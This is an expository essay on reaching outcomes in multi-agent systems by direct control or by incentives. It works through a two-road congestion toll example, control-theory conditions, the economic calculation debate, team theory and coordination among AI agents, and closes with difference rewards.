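# Direct control versus steering through incentives in systems of many interacting agents

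## Two ways to move a system of agents

Direct control and steering are two ways to bring a system of many agents, such as the drivers in a city or the traders in a market, to an outcome that somebody wants. Under direct control, that person sets the agents' actions. Under steering, the agents choose for themselves, and the person changes what they gain or lose from each choice. Adam Smith used chess to explain the difficulty with control in *The Man of System*, a passage from *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. The "man of system" is a reformer who imagines he can arrange the members of a society as a hand arranges pieces on a board. Smith objected that chess pieces move only when the hand moves them, while in society "every single piece has a principle of motion of its own". Society runs well when that motion agrees with the legislator's, he argued, and falls into disorder when the two conflict.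 The book first appeared in 1759, but Smith wrote Part Six, which contains this passage, for the sixth edition of May 1790, according to AdamSmithWorks' *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS* (2020).

In Smith's passage the two motions either happen to agree or they don't. Incentives matter because they can sometimes bring about the agreement.

The *designer* is the single optimiser, a person or a machine, that wants the whole system to reach some outcome. The designer's ranking of outcomes is the *system goal*. An *agent* is a part of the system that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, and a *lever* is a variable that the designer can set directly. *Direct control* means reaching an outcome by setting the actions that produce it. An *incentive* is a change in what an agent gains or loses from an action it remains free to choose, and *steering* means moving the system through incentives.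 The two methods can overlap, since a large enough tax on a road empties it as surely as a barrier would. *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) uses this point to compare taxes with road closures.

In game theory, a *game* consists of the agents, the actions open to each, and what each agent gets from every combination of actions. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the designer or the agents. The designer's benchmark is the *first best*, the best outcome it could reach if it had full knowledge and set every action. A designer that can set every action but lacks full knowledge may still miss the first best.

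### Two roads and a toll

A network of two roads shows how the methods differ. One unit of traffic has to get from one town to another, and it is made up of so many drivers that no single one affects congestion. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road is shorter but gets congested, and takes x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it. Roughgarden (2007) builds up the theory of selfish traffic from this case in *Routing Games*.

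Suppose that the system goal is the least total travel time, and that a dispatcher can assign every driver to a road. Sending a share x down the narrow road gives a total of

(1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x².

The slope of this expression is 2x − 1, which is zero at x = 1/2. So the dispatcher sends half the drivers down each road, for a total of 3/4, which is the first best.

If the drivers choose their own routes, anyone on the wide road gains by switching, because the narrow road takes less than an hour until all the traffic is on it. The switching stops only when every driver is on the narrow road and takes the full hour. Nobody gains by going back, since the wide road also takes an hour. This is the only equilibrium, and its total travel time is 1.

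The ratio of the two totals, 4/3, is called the price of anarchy. Roughgarden proves that it can't be higher on any network where each road's delay is a straight-line function of its traffic. If delays can rise more steeply, the ratio has no upper limit. If the narrow road took x¹⁰ hours, all the drivers would still take it and spend an hour each, while the best split would put about 79% of them there, for a total of roughly 0.28.

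The loss arises because a driver who joins the narrow road considers only their own delay, x, and not the extra delay they cause the drivers already there, which adds up to another x. Economists call this harm to others an externality. At the best split it equals 1/2, so the designer can charge a toll on the narrow road worth 1/2 hour to drivers. The delay plus the toll is then x + 1/2, which equals the wide road's delay of 1 when x = 1/2. Half the drivers take each road, and total travel time falls to 3/4.

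The effect of a toll on drivers also depends on what happens to the money. The toll raises 1/2 from half the drivers, or 1/4 in all. Before any refund, a driver on the wide road bears an hour, and a driver on the narrow road bears half an hour plus a toll worth another half. Everyone is as badly off as with no toll, and the designer keeps the whole saving. If the designer refunds 1/4 to every driver, whichever road they took, each driver's net cost falls to 3/4. Refunding only those who paid the toll would cancel the incentive. Cole and colleagues point out that the standard guarantee for tolls assumes the toll can be refunded, and that this assumption often fails, for instance when the "toll" is time spent in a queue.

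The toll produces the same total travel time as the dispatcher, but it leaves no driver wanting to switch roads. Under the dispatcher, half the drivers spend an hour travelling and would switch if they could, so someone has to keep them there.

The economist Arthur Pigou described this example, without numbers, in 1920. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) shows that he meant it to prove that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much. Frank Knight replied in 1924 that a private owner of the congested road would charge the efficient price without any tax, and Pigou dropped the example from later editions. Knight's claim holds for the numbers used here. An owner who charges t keeps a share 1 − t of the traffic and earns t(1 − t), which is greatest at the efficient toll, t = 1/2. But the owner keeps the proceeds, and the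 drivers are no better off than before.

### What the designer can set, see and know

The toll-setter sets a single number instead of choosing a road for every driver, as the dispatcher does. *A Perspective on Incentive Design* (Ratliff, Dong and colleagues, 2018) gives the general form of the toll-setter's problem. A principal (the designer) announces a rule γ that attaches a response γ(u), such as a payment, to each action u. The agent then picks the action that maximises its own utility J_A(u, γ(u)). The principal looks for a rule under which the agent's choice also maximises the principal's utility J_P. In the two-road example, γ is a charge of 1/2 for the narrow road and nothing for the wide one. Drivers have to know the toll before they choose and believe that it will stand, so the designer must be able to commit to it, which is not always possible.

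In practice, incentives are usually cruder than a price on every congested road. Since January 2025, New York City has charged passenger vehicles $9 to enter its central business district during the day. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) estimate that the charge raised speeds inside the zone by 11%, and that speeds rose outside it too. But they describe existing schemes as far from the theoretical first best, because they price only some roads and hours, often at a flat rate.

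Direct control requires the designer to observe more than a toll does. A toll requires a record of who uses the narrow road, and a dispatcher needs at least that much to catch drivers who ignore their assignments. To keep the split optimal when the volume of traffic changes, the dispatcher must also count cars, filling the narrow road to a load of 1/2 and diverting the rest. If only half the usual traffic turns up, the best plan puts all of it on the narrow road, for a total of 1/4, but a dispatcher who still sends half the cars each way gets 5/16. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini, 2017) shows that on this network a toll of 1/2 produces the best split at any volume, without a count of cars.

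That result is partly due to a lucky choice of toll. If the designer had expected a quarter of the actual traffic and set the toll to the externality at that volume, which is 1/4, three quarters of the drivers would have taken the narrow road, for a total delay of 13/16. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues find that tolls that work at every volume exist whenever each road's delay is a constant plus a multiple of traffic raised to a power that is the same for all roads. For any delay curve without this form, they construct a two-road network with no such toll.

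The dispatcher used no knowledge of the agents' preferences, while the toll-setter used a good deal, since a charge of 1/2 works only if drivers regard it as equal to half an hour. Ratliff and colleagues observe that fields differ in what they assume the designer knows. Economists typically assume it knows only a probability distribution over the agents' preferences and ask what it can do with that. Control theorists have more often assumed it has reliable information that the agents cannot manipulate, which lets them avoid the problems of both hidden preferences and hidden actions.

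### Drivers who value time differently

Suppose a quarter of the drivers are in a hurry and would pay 2 to save an hour, while the others would pay only 0.5. Each driver knows which group they are in, but the designer does not. An agent's *type* consists of what it privately knows about its own preferences, abilities and information.

The system goal could now mean either of two things. One is to minimize total travel time, as before. The other is to minimize the total value of the time lost, counting each hour at what it is worth to the driver who loses it. The two goals agreed when all drivers were alike. The table shows both totals, with all tolls refunded equally.

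| | Total travel time | Money value of that time |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers choose, no toll | 1 | 0.875 |
| Dispatcher sends a random half to each road | 0.75 | 0.656 |
| Toll of 0.25 on the narrow road | 0.75 | 0.563 |
| Toll of 0.5 on the narrow road | 0.813 | 0.5 |

If the goal is to minimize travel time, the dispatcher can send any half of the drivers down the narrow road, so it still doesn't need to know their preferences. The toll-setter now does need to know them, because the toll must be one that half the drivers would pay for the half hour the narrow road saves at an even split. Here that toll is 0.25, half of what an hour is worth to the median driver. The old toll of 0.5 deters every driver who is not in a hurry and leaves the narrow road underused.

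If the goal is to minimize the total value of travel time, the advantage shifts from the dispatcher to the toll-setter. The best plan reserves the narrow road for the quarter of drivers who are in a hurry, for a total of 0.5. The dispatcher has to know which drivers those are and can't find out by asking, because everyone prefers the narrow road and would claim to be in a hurry. The toll-setter needs only a rough idea of how many hurried drivers there are and what their time is worth, because any toll between 0.375 and 1.5 leads only the hurried drivers to choose the narrow road. A dispatcher with full knowledge can always do at least as well as incentives, but the toll does better here when both have the same limited information about drivers.

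Beyond the two-road case, Cole and colleagues prove that on any network with a single origin and destination, some set of tolls minimizes total travel time however drivers trade money against time, provided that every driver cares about money at least a little. *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (2026) reports that later work has fully described which traffic patterns tolls can produce with such mixed drivers when traffic is treated as a steady flow. The right tolls still have to be found, and the textbook formula, which charges each driver for the delay he or she causes as though all drivers weighed money alike, can do harm. In an example from *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019), drivers already reach the lowest possible total travel time, 4, without tolls. The formula's tolls raise it to 5 because drivers who hardly notice the charge respond differently from those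 who do.

A designer who knows every group's size and value of time may still be unable to compute the correct charge if it can't see which drivers are on which route. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025) studies a planner who can observe only the total traffic on each route. If half the traffic on the two roads is on the narrow one, the cost that one more car imposes on the others there could be anything from 0.25, if none of them are in a hurry, to 0.625, if all the hurried drivers are there. Fujishima's planner charges as if each route carried the mix of drivers that it would carry at the optimum. For two groups on a simple network, drivers who gradually switch to whichever route is best for them then end up at the optimum. Even a planner who could see the mix and charged the true externality at every moment might not reach the optimum, because the drivers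 could settle in a worse equilibrium.

A designer who doesn't know the agents' preferences can also set incentives by observing their behavior. To minimize travel time on the two roads, the designer could raise the toll whenever more than half the traffic takes the narrow road and lower it whenever less does. The toll would reach 0.25 without the designer learning anyone's value of time. *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (2022) develops this approach for larger networks, using only past traffic counts to set tolls. The approach takes time and relies on drivers not gaming the adjustment.

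### Four questions

The dispatcher could direct every driver and keep drivers on roads they wanted to leave. One question, then, is when direct control is possible at all, and how much of a system a designer must be able to set and observe to bring it to a chosen state.

Incentives also have limits. In the two-road example, a single price achieved the first-best outcome, but the designer knew roughly what drivers wanted and could refund the money. When preferences are private, some outcomes provably cannot be achieved under any rules. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the designer knows neither the preferences nor the abilities of the AI agents.

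Cleverer agents may still need a designer. Better individual choices don't help on the two roads, because every driver is already choosing the best road given what the others do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the same point about learning algorithms, arguing that the gap between independent learners and a central planner calls for a toll rather than a better optimiser. Still, if all drivers value time alike, there is a *joint solution*, a combination of actions that every agent prefers to what they reach separately. Half the drivers could take the wide road, and each of the others could pay one of them 1/4, leaving everyone at 3/4. Whether more intelligent agents would find such a bargain and keep to it is an open question that the equilibrium alone does not settle.

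The designer also has to choose a goal and define it in terms of something measurable. Minimizing total travel time and minimizing the total value of that time are equivalent when all drivers value time equally, but they require different tolls when drivers value time differently. For larger systems, it is far from obvious which goals anyone can specify that well.

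## What direct control requires

The dispatcher on the two roads could send any car down either road, count the traffic, predict the delays from two short formulas and find the best split with a line of algebra. In a larger system, any of these steps can fail. Direct control requires enough ways to act on the system to bring it to the desired state, enough observation to know its current state, a model that predicts the effects of those actions, and enough computing power to find a good plan in time.

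### Two rooms and a heater

Control theory has an exact test for whether a designer has enough levers. Take two adjoining rooms, and let T₁ and T₂ be the number of degrees by which each is warmer than the air outside. Every hour, each room loses a tenth of its warmth to the outdoors, and a fifth of the difference between the rooms passes through the wall. If u₁ and u₂ are the heat supplied to each room, measured in degrees, the temperatures an hour later are

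T₁(next) = 0.7 T₁ + 0.2 T₂ + u₁

T₂(next) = 0.2 T₁ + 0.7 T₂ + u₂.

Control theorists write such a system as x(next) = Ax + Bu, where x is the list of temperatures, the matrix A describes how they change when left alone, and B describes what the levers u do to them. Around 1960, Rudolf Kalman showed that a designer can drive a system with n variables from any state to any other exactly when the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning that its columns include n independent directions. B is the immediate effect of a push on the levers, AB is what remains of it one step later, and so on.

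Suppose only the first room has a heater. Then B is (1, 0) and AB is (0.7, 0.2). These point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and one heater can produce any pair of temperatures. To make both rooms 4 degrees warmer than outdoors, starting from outdoor temperature, the designer heats the first room by 20 degrees. An hour later, the first room is 14 degrees warmer than outdoors and the second is 4 degrees warmer. Cooling the first room by 10 degrees then leaves both rooms 4 degrees warmer than outdoors.

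The plan needs a heater that can also cool. Kalman's condition assumes that the designer can push a lever as far as necessary in either direction. With heating alone, the second room would never get as warm as the first. The designer also can't always hold a state after reaching it. The second room has no heat source of its own and can only hold steady at two thirds of the first room's warmth, so the designer can't keep both at 4.

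Now suppose that both rooms have heaters, but a single dial gives them equal power. B is (1, 1) and AB is (0.9, 0.9). These point in the same direction, so the rank is only 1. Subtracting one temperature equation from the other shows that the difference between the rooms halves every hour, whatever the dial setting and however powerful the heaters. An equal toll on both roads would fail for the same reason. It wouldn't change the difference between the roads, so every driver would stay on the narrow one.

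### Observation and models

Kalman found a corresponding condition for observation. With a thermometer in the first room, the designer can work out both temperatures, because two readings an hour apart show how much heat came through the wall. If the thermometer shows only the average of the two rooms, no number of readings will let the designer work out the difference between them.

These inferences depend on the model. If the wall is thicker than the designer thinks, and only a tenth of the temperature difference passes through it each hour, the plan to bring both rooms to 4 degrees leaves one at 6 and the other at 2. A designer that keeps measuring can correct the error afterwards, which is why control engineers rely on feedback instead of a fixed plan.

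Feedback is also limited by the number of responses the controller has. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, stated this limit in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. Suppose that D disturbances can hit a system, that the controller has R responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the controller can't hold the system to fewer than D/R outcomes. This is because if only K outcomes occur, each response can deal with at most K disturbances, so all the responses together can deal with at most R × K, which must be at least D. For example, if the weather has nine levels and a heater has three settings, the room will end up at three or more different temperatures. If the heater's sensor can only distinguish cold from mild, the controller can use only two of the settings, and the minimum rises to five.

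Roger Conant and Ashby published a more famous theorem in 1970, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their setting, the system is in one of several states, the regulator picks a response, perhaps at random, and the state and response together determine the outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it has the lowest possible entropy. They proved that the simplest such regulator never randomizes, so its response is a function of the system's state. If it mixed two responses in the same state and they led to different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by favoring the response with the more common outcome. If they led to the same outcome, it could be made simpler by dropping one of them.

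This result is much weaker than the title suggests. "Model" here means only that the system's state determines the regulator's response. A thermostat that switches on below 19 degrees qualifies, though it contains no description of the house and makes no predictions. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can respond to the true state. A heater that reliably kept a house at freezing point would be a good regulator by this definition, because the outcome is perfectly predictable.

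In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) infers from the theorem that any attempt to control a system more complex than the model will be imperfect. The proof doesn't support a claim that general, because a function can ignore most of the differences between states, as the thermostat does. Ashby's law supports a narrower claim, that control will be imperfect if the disturbances that call for different responses outnumber the responses available. Manheim's claim is better supported for systems of agents, where a model also has to cover what the other agents will choose. In two-player Texas hold'em poker, the cards alone allow about 2.8 trillion situations. Even with restricted betting, the players' choices raise the number to about 10¹⁸.

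### The calculation debate

The largest system anyone has seriously proposed to control directly is a national economy. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) traces the debate over whether this is possible, known as the socialist calculation debate, to Ludwig von Mises. In 1920 Mises argued that if the state owned all the means of production, there would be no market prices for capital goods, and so no way to allocate them efficiently. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could announce prices itself, raising them where there were shortages and lowering them where there were surpluses. Lange's board is more like the toll-setter than the dispatcher, since factory managers respond to its prices. By the 1960s, Lange thought an electronic computer could solve the equations directly in under a second, though he accepted that some economies might be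 too complex for any machine.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, had already argued that the main problem was that nobody has all the data, rather than the difficulty of solving the equations. For someone who had all the data, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. But much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Statistics lose this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location or quality, and the knowledge goes out of date quickly. Hayek concluded that decisions have to be left to the person on the spot, and that prices can supply the rest of what that person needs to know. When tin becomes scarce, its users need to see that the price has risen, but they don't need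 to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Suppose that the planner somehow had the data. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long the computation would take. The planner has to choose the quantity of every good so as to maximize the total value of output without using more of any resource than exists. If all the relationships are linear, this is a linear program. For n variables, m constraints and a permitted error of ε, the best guarantee that Shalizi knew of was a number of steps proportional to

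(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε).

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, n, the work grows as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012, commercial software on a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes. Shalizi generously rounded that time down to one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With a thousand places, that makes 12 billion variables. Because solving time grows much faster than the number of variables, a single plan would take roughly a thousand years.

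Shalizi also ruled out the obvious shortcuts. Accepting a rougher answer saves little time, because the permitted error enters the formula only through a logarithm. As far as anyone knew, computing the best prices and letting firms do the rest was as hard as computing the whole plan. Splitting the problem among many processors works only if the parts hardly affect one another, and in an economy they all compete at least for labor. Processors that ignored one another's decisions would behave much like firms in a market. The formula also leaves out economies of scale. A scheduled flight, for example, has a large fixed cost however few people are on it, and no general method is reliably fast for problems with costs of this kind.

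The computer scientist Paul Cockshott argued that planning was tractable because, when each good needs only a few inputs, the number of computing steps grows roughly in proportion to the number of goods. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replied that Cockshott's method only adds up the resources that a given plan requires. Someone must already have done the hard part, which is deciding how much of everything to make and which technique to use for each product.

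### What faster computers and AI change

Of these objections, the one about computing time is the most likely to weaken. Shalizi called the difficulties a matter of scale and not of principle, and accepted that planning works when the data are good, the goal is clear and the problem is small enough. Cutting a computation from a thousand years to one takes a computer a thousand times faster, or about ten doublings of speed. Algorithms have improved too. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved a bound on the time needed to solve linear programs that grows roughly as n^2.37. At that rate, a problem a thousand times larger takes about 13 million times as long. But a theoretical bound doesn't by itself make practical software faster, and this one doesn't cover problems with fixed costs.

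*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies of 150 sectors. Each was scored by a welfare loss that combined shortages, inequality, corruption, administrative cost and several other harms. The planner's average loss was 0.10, even though its demand data contained errors, against 0.31 for a market of adaptive firms and 0.27 for a market with extra arbitrage and hedging. Fernández Salguero warns that the design favors the planner, which used the table showing what inputs each sector needs, while the firms did not. In a typical simulated economy, 41% of sectors had no firms. The planner also had an easier task than Shalizi's, because it mainly had to calculate how much each sector must produce to meet a given demand, with one fixed recipe per good.

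Brynjolfsson and Hitzig address Hayek's objection directly. They argue that AI turns local know-how into data that a headquarters can copy, and lets the headquarters process more of it at once. In their model, coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a local manager's extra effort by λ. Without headquarters, a manager can realize only a share α of that effort's uncoordinated value. If there are N managers and headquarters can process information about K of them, central ownership is certain to do better when

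λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

In a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.5 whose headquarters can keep track of 25, coordination has to multiply the value of effort about sixfold to guarantee that centralizing is worthwhile. If headquarters can keep track of all 100, a factor of about 1.5 is enough.

One example is Walmart, which began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Central managers came to decide what each store stocked, using live sales data. Such technology may also help avoid the problem of unreliable reports, since a till records customers' purchases whether or not the store manager would have reported them.

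In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that knowledge can also move the other way, from headquarters to local owners. A café chain's headquarters has know-how in areas such as marketing and supply chains, while much of what the local manager does is already in the franchise manual. A café owner whose AI could forecast demand and manage stock might not need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect centralization to prevail where local decisions strongly affect one another. Much of their evidence comes from retail chains using older information technology, so it can't settle how strongly more capable AI would push in either direction.

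Neither side says much about people who deliberately mislead the planner. Hayek's argument applies even if everyone is honest, because the shipper's knowledge is hard to pass on. A factory manager who wants an easy production target, by contrast, knows what the factory can make but has a reason to understate it. A faster computer can't correct the false figure. Better data can expose a lie about stocks or sales, but there is less evidence of what people want or how much effort a task takes them. Fernández Salguero's simulation did include penalties that made one pattern of exaggeration unprofitable, but other kinds of lie might still be profitable.

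Direct control requires gathering information from the agents, even when one machine does all the computing. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) points out that the information behind collective decisions is almost always dispersed, while the computation can be centralized to any degree. An auctioneer, for example, can work out the winner alone but has to get the bids from the bidders.

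In *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026), a planner for a system of AI agents tries to minimize the sum of a system loss, which it knows, and the agents' private costs. It can't do this centrally because it has no authority to dictate actions and the agents have no reason to disclose their costs truthfully. Instead, the planner puts a price on each agent's effect on the system loss, and each agent weighs that price against its own costs. If the costs were public and the planner could assign every action, the prices would only be a way of distributing the computation.

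### A coordinator that sets every input

A designer may control every action and still lack the agents' private information. *Surrogate Optimal Control for Strategic Multi-Agent Systems* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2019) studies this situation, using the example of a building manager who sets the heating and cooling in each of four rooms and knows how heat moves between them. Each occupant has a preferred temperature and a private view of how much energy comfort is worth, but can't adjust the controls. The manager's goal is to minimize the sum of the occupants' costs.

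Asking people what they prefer doesn't work, because they can gain by exaggerating. Suppose two people share a room, and each person's discomfort is the square of the distance from their preferred temperature. One prefers 18 degrees and the other 22. A manager who believes them chooses 20, which minimizes their total discomfort. If the second person claims to want 26, the manager chooses 22, the temperature that person actually prefers.

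Hespanhol and Aswani address this with a fee. The coordinator announces a simple formula, and the occupants report the numbers that fit it to their own costs, so they don't have to describe those costs in full. They also report the temperatures they expect and how much a little extra heat would change their costs. The coordinator computes the best plan for the reported costs, then charges each occupant for their room's effect on neighboring rooms, at a rate based on the neighbors' reports. The rest of the fee penalizes wrong predictions and is zero in equilibrium. Charging for harm to others also removes the reason to exaggerate in the shared room. If the second person had to pay for the first one's discomfort, their own best temperature would be 20 degrees, and they would get it by reporting honestly.

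Hespanhol and Aswani prove that, with these fees, the plan a fully informed coordinator would choose is an equilibrium in which the occupants report their true marginal costs. But the occupants could play that equilibrium from the start only if they already knew the best plan. Hespanhol and Aswani propose that they learn it through repeated rounds of reporting, but do not prove that they always will. In a simulation of the four rooms, temperatures stayed close to those a fully informed coordinator would have chosen, and after a few steps the total cost was the same. Aiming every room at the average preferred temperature did poorly. But all the simulated occupants followed a prescribed rule for updating their reports, so the simulation did not test what would happen if one of them tried to gain by lying.

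## Agents given a common goal

The occupants of the four-room building had reason to exaggerate because they wanted different temperatures. If they had all wanted what the manager wanted, honest reports would have served them best. People rarely share a goal so completely, but the builder of a system of AI agents can try to give every agent the same goal through training or instructions.

A designer can therefore set agents' goals, limit their options or change their payoffs. In the two-road example, the designer could persuade drivers to care about everyone's travel time, close the narrow road once half the traffic is on it, or charge the toll.

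Changing the drivers' goal works as well as the toll. Drivers who care about total travel time count both their own delay and the delay they cause others, so half of them take each road. Nobody has to pay or guard the barrier. But the drivers have to know how much traffic is on the narrow road, and having a common goal doesn't give them that information.

### Teams whose members see different things

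The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of this problem in the 1950s and 1960s and set it out in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). In their sense, a team is a group whose members share one payoff but have different information. If θ is the true state of the world and member i sees only a signal yᵢ, the team looks for decision rules d₁, …, dₙ that maximize the average value of

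u(d₁(y₁), …, dₙ(yₙ), θ).

Each rule can use only its own member's signal. A dispatcher who saw every signal could let every action depend on all of them.

Suppose all the traffic on the two roads comes from two convoys of trucks. Each convoy is half a unit of traffic, has to stay together, and travels on four days out of five, independently of the other. Both want the lowest total travel time. When both travel, they should take different roads, for a total of 3/4. A convoy travelling alone should take the narrow road, for a total of 1/4. If a dispatcher knew each morning which convoys were travelling and assigned their roads, the total travel time would average 0.56 a day.

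If each convoy knows only its own plans, the best they can do is agree that the first always takes the narrow road and the second always takes the wide one. They average 0.60, because the second convoy sometimes takes the wide road while the narrow one is empty. The loss of 0.04 comes from missing information, not from conflicting goals. A daily message from the first convoy would recover the 0.04, and is worth sending if sending it uses up less than that.

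The convoys also have to agree in advance on which gets the narrow road. If both reason the same way and choose it, the average rises to 0.72. This is a real risk for copies of one AI model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game together at the same moment, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name.

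Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, put more weight on conflicting goals. A supervising agent (the principal) hands out subtasks to other agents and can't see everything they know or do. They attribute agency loss, the gap between the outcome the principal intends and the one it gets, to the combination of private information and diverging goals. They consider private information harmless by itself, since agents with aligned incentives report truthfully. That holds if reporting everything relevant takes the agents no time or effort, but the convoys lose 0.04 a day even though they are honest.

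### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Radner proved in 1962 that if a team's payoff is quadratic and its members' signals are normally distributed, the best rule for each member is linear in what that member sees. The proof requires that no member's action changes what another member sees. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen constructed a two-agent problem, also with a quadratic payoff and normally distributed noise, in which the first agent's action does change what the second sees. Nonlinear rules do better in that problem than the best linear ones.

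A number x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first agent sees x exactly and can shift it by any amount u, which adds a penalty of 0.04u². The second agent sees only a measurement of the shifted number, with a random error of standard deviation 1, and uses it to guess the shifted number. The square of the guess's error is added as a second penalty. Both agents want to minimize the sum of the two penalties.

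A single controller with access to both readings would leave x alone and guess it exactly, for a cost of 0. The team's best linear rules cost about 0.96, hardly better than leaving x alone and relying on the noisy measurement. The team does much better if the first agent moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. The shifts cost 0.40 on average, and the second agent can then tell 5 from −5 almost without error. Researchers have since brought the cost down to about 0.167 with rules that sort x into more than two groups.

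These rules work because the first agent's action also gives the second agent information. Moving x to a round number makes x easier to recognize. An agent's best action in a team can therefore look wasteful to anyone who judges it only by its direct effect, and such actions are hard to find. In 1986 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that a whole-number version of Witsenhausen's problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a reliably fast method for solving it.

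### Planning for two

The difficulty grows when the agents act repeatedly. Suppose two agents share a goal, and in each round each agent takes one of two actions and then makes one of two possible observations. A plan for five rounds must specify an action for each of the 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible observation histories. Each agent therefore has 2³¹ (about two billion) possible plans, and the pair has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. With ten rounds, each agent has about 10³⁰⁸ possible plans.

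One agent acting alone would have as many plans as either member of the pair, but it wouldn't have to compare them all. It could work backward from the last round and choose the best action for each history separately. In a team, the best action after one history depends on what the partner will do after every history the partner might have seen, so an agent can't choose its actions separately.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this difference is fundamental. Planning over a fixed number of rounds is NEXP-complete even for two agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. No algorithm can solve every such planning problem in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly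 exponential time, which grows like the number of plans above. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) treats planning for one agent with partial information as a much easier special case of the same model.

The theorem concerns exact solutions in the worst case, and a team may find a good plan without finding the best one. If the agents could share every observation instantly and freely, they could plan as one agent. So the results apply most strongly to teams that can't communicate much or well.

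### Honest agents that fail to share what they know

AI agents can exchange long messages in seconds, but they often leave out the information that matters. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If the two types are equally likely and each agent reports the probability that the order was correct, both honestly answer 50%, and neither learns anything. In a test with 60 cases of matching orders to products, correctly combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers, while passing on the underlying facts gave 60.

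An agent may also not know which of its facts another agent needs. In a second test, one agent held a table, another knew which entry mattered, and messages could contain only 64 tokens (words or parts of words). The second agent answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when the first sent as much of the table as would fit, and all 100 when it could ask first. Encoding the table more compactly removed the advantage of asking for small tables. But with a table of 1,024 entries, the receiving agent answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly even when the whole table arrived, until Chu and Shen gave it more room to reason.

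Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, measured how much dispersing facts hurts performance on more realistic problems from law, finance, medicine and software. They identified the facts needed for each decision and either gave them all to one model or spread them across a team with a shared payoff. Across eight models, spreading the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points. The rate fell another 19.9 points when team members had to find their facts in longer documents.

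More communication can make a team perform worse. On a set of tax problems, Park and colleagues had all team members report at once, including some who had no relevant facts, only other source material. The team succeeded 21% of the time. Deleting those members' messages, with nothing else changed, raised the success rate to 69%.

Groups also tend to base decisions on facts that all their members know. In a test by Anthropic, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favored the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favored the better one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other Claude models 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups have the same trouble. In 65 studies cited in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*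 (2026), they spent more time on shared facts than on facts only one member had, and solved such problems far less often than groups with complete information.

### Paying each agent for its contribution

A common goal can also be a poor signal to learn from. If a thousand agents all receive the system's total value as their reward, one agent's good choice makes almost no difference to what it receives, and the other agents' choices drown it out. Around 2000 David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, developed a remedy that researchers now call the *difference reward*. It pays agent i the system's value with the agent minus its value without the agent:

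Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i).

If the other agents' choices stay the same, agent i cannot change the second term, so any choice that raises the agent's reward raises the system's value by the same amount.

On the two roads, G is minus the total travel time. With ten drivers, the narrow road takes n/10 hours when n of them use it. The fifth driver on the narrow road spends 0.5 hours there and delays each of the other four by 0.1 hours, so that driver's difference reward is −0.9. On the wide road it would be −1. A sixth driver on the narrow road would spend 0.6 hours there and add a total of 0.5 hours to the others' journeys, for a reward of −1.1. That driver therefore prefers the wide road, and five drivers end up on each.

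Drivers already bear their own delay, so the designer only has to charge them for the delay they cause others. That charge is 0.4 for the fifth driver and would be 0.5 for a sixth. As the drivers become smaller and more numerous, both charges approach the toll of 1/2.

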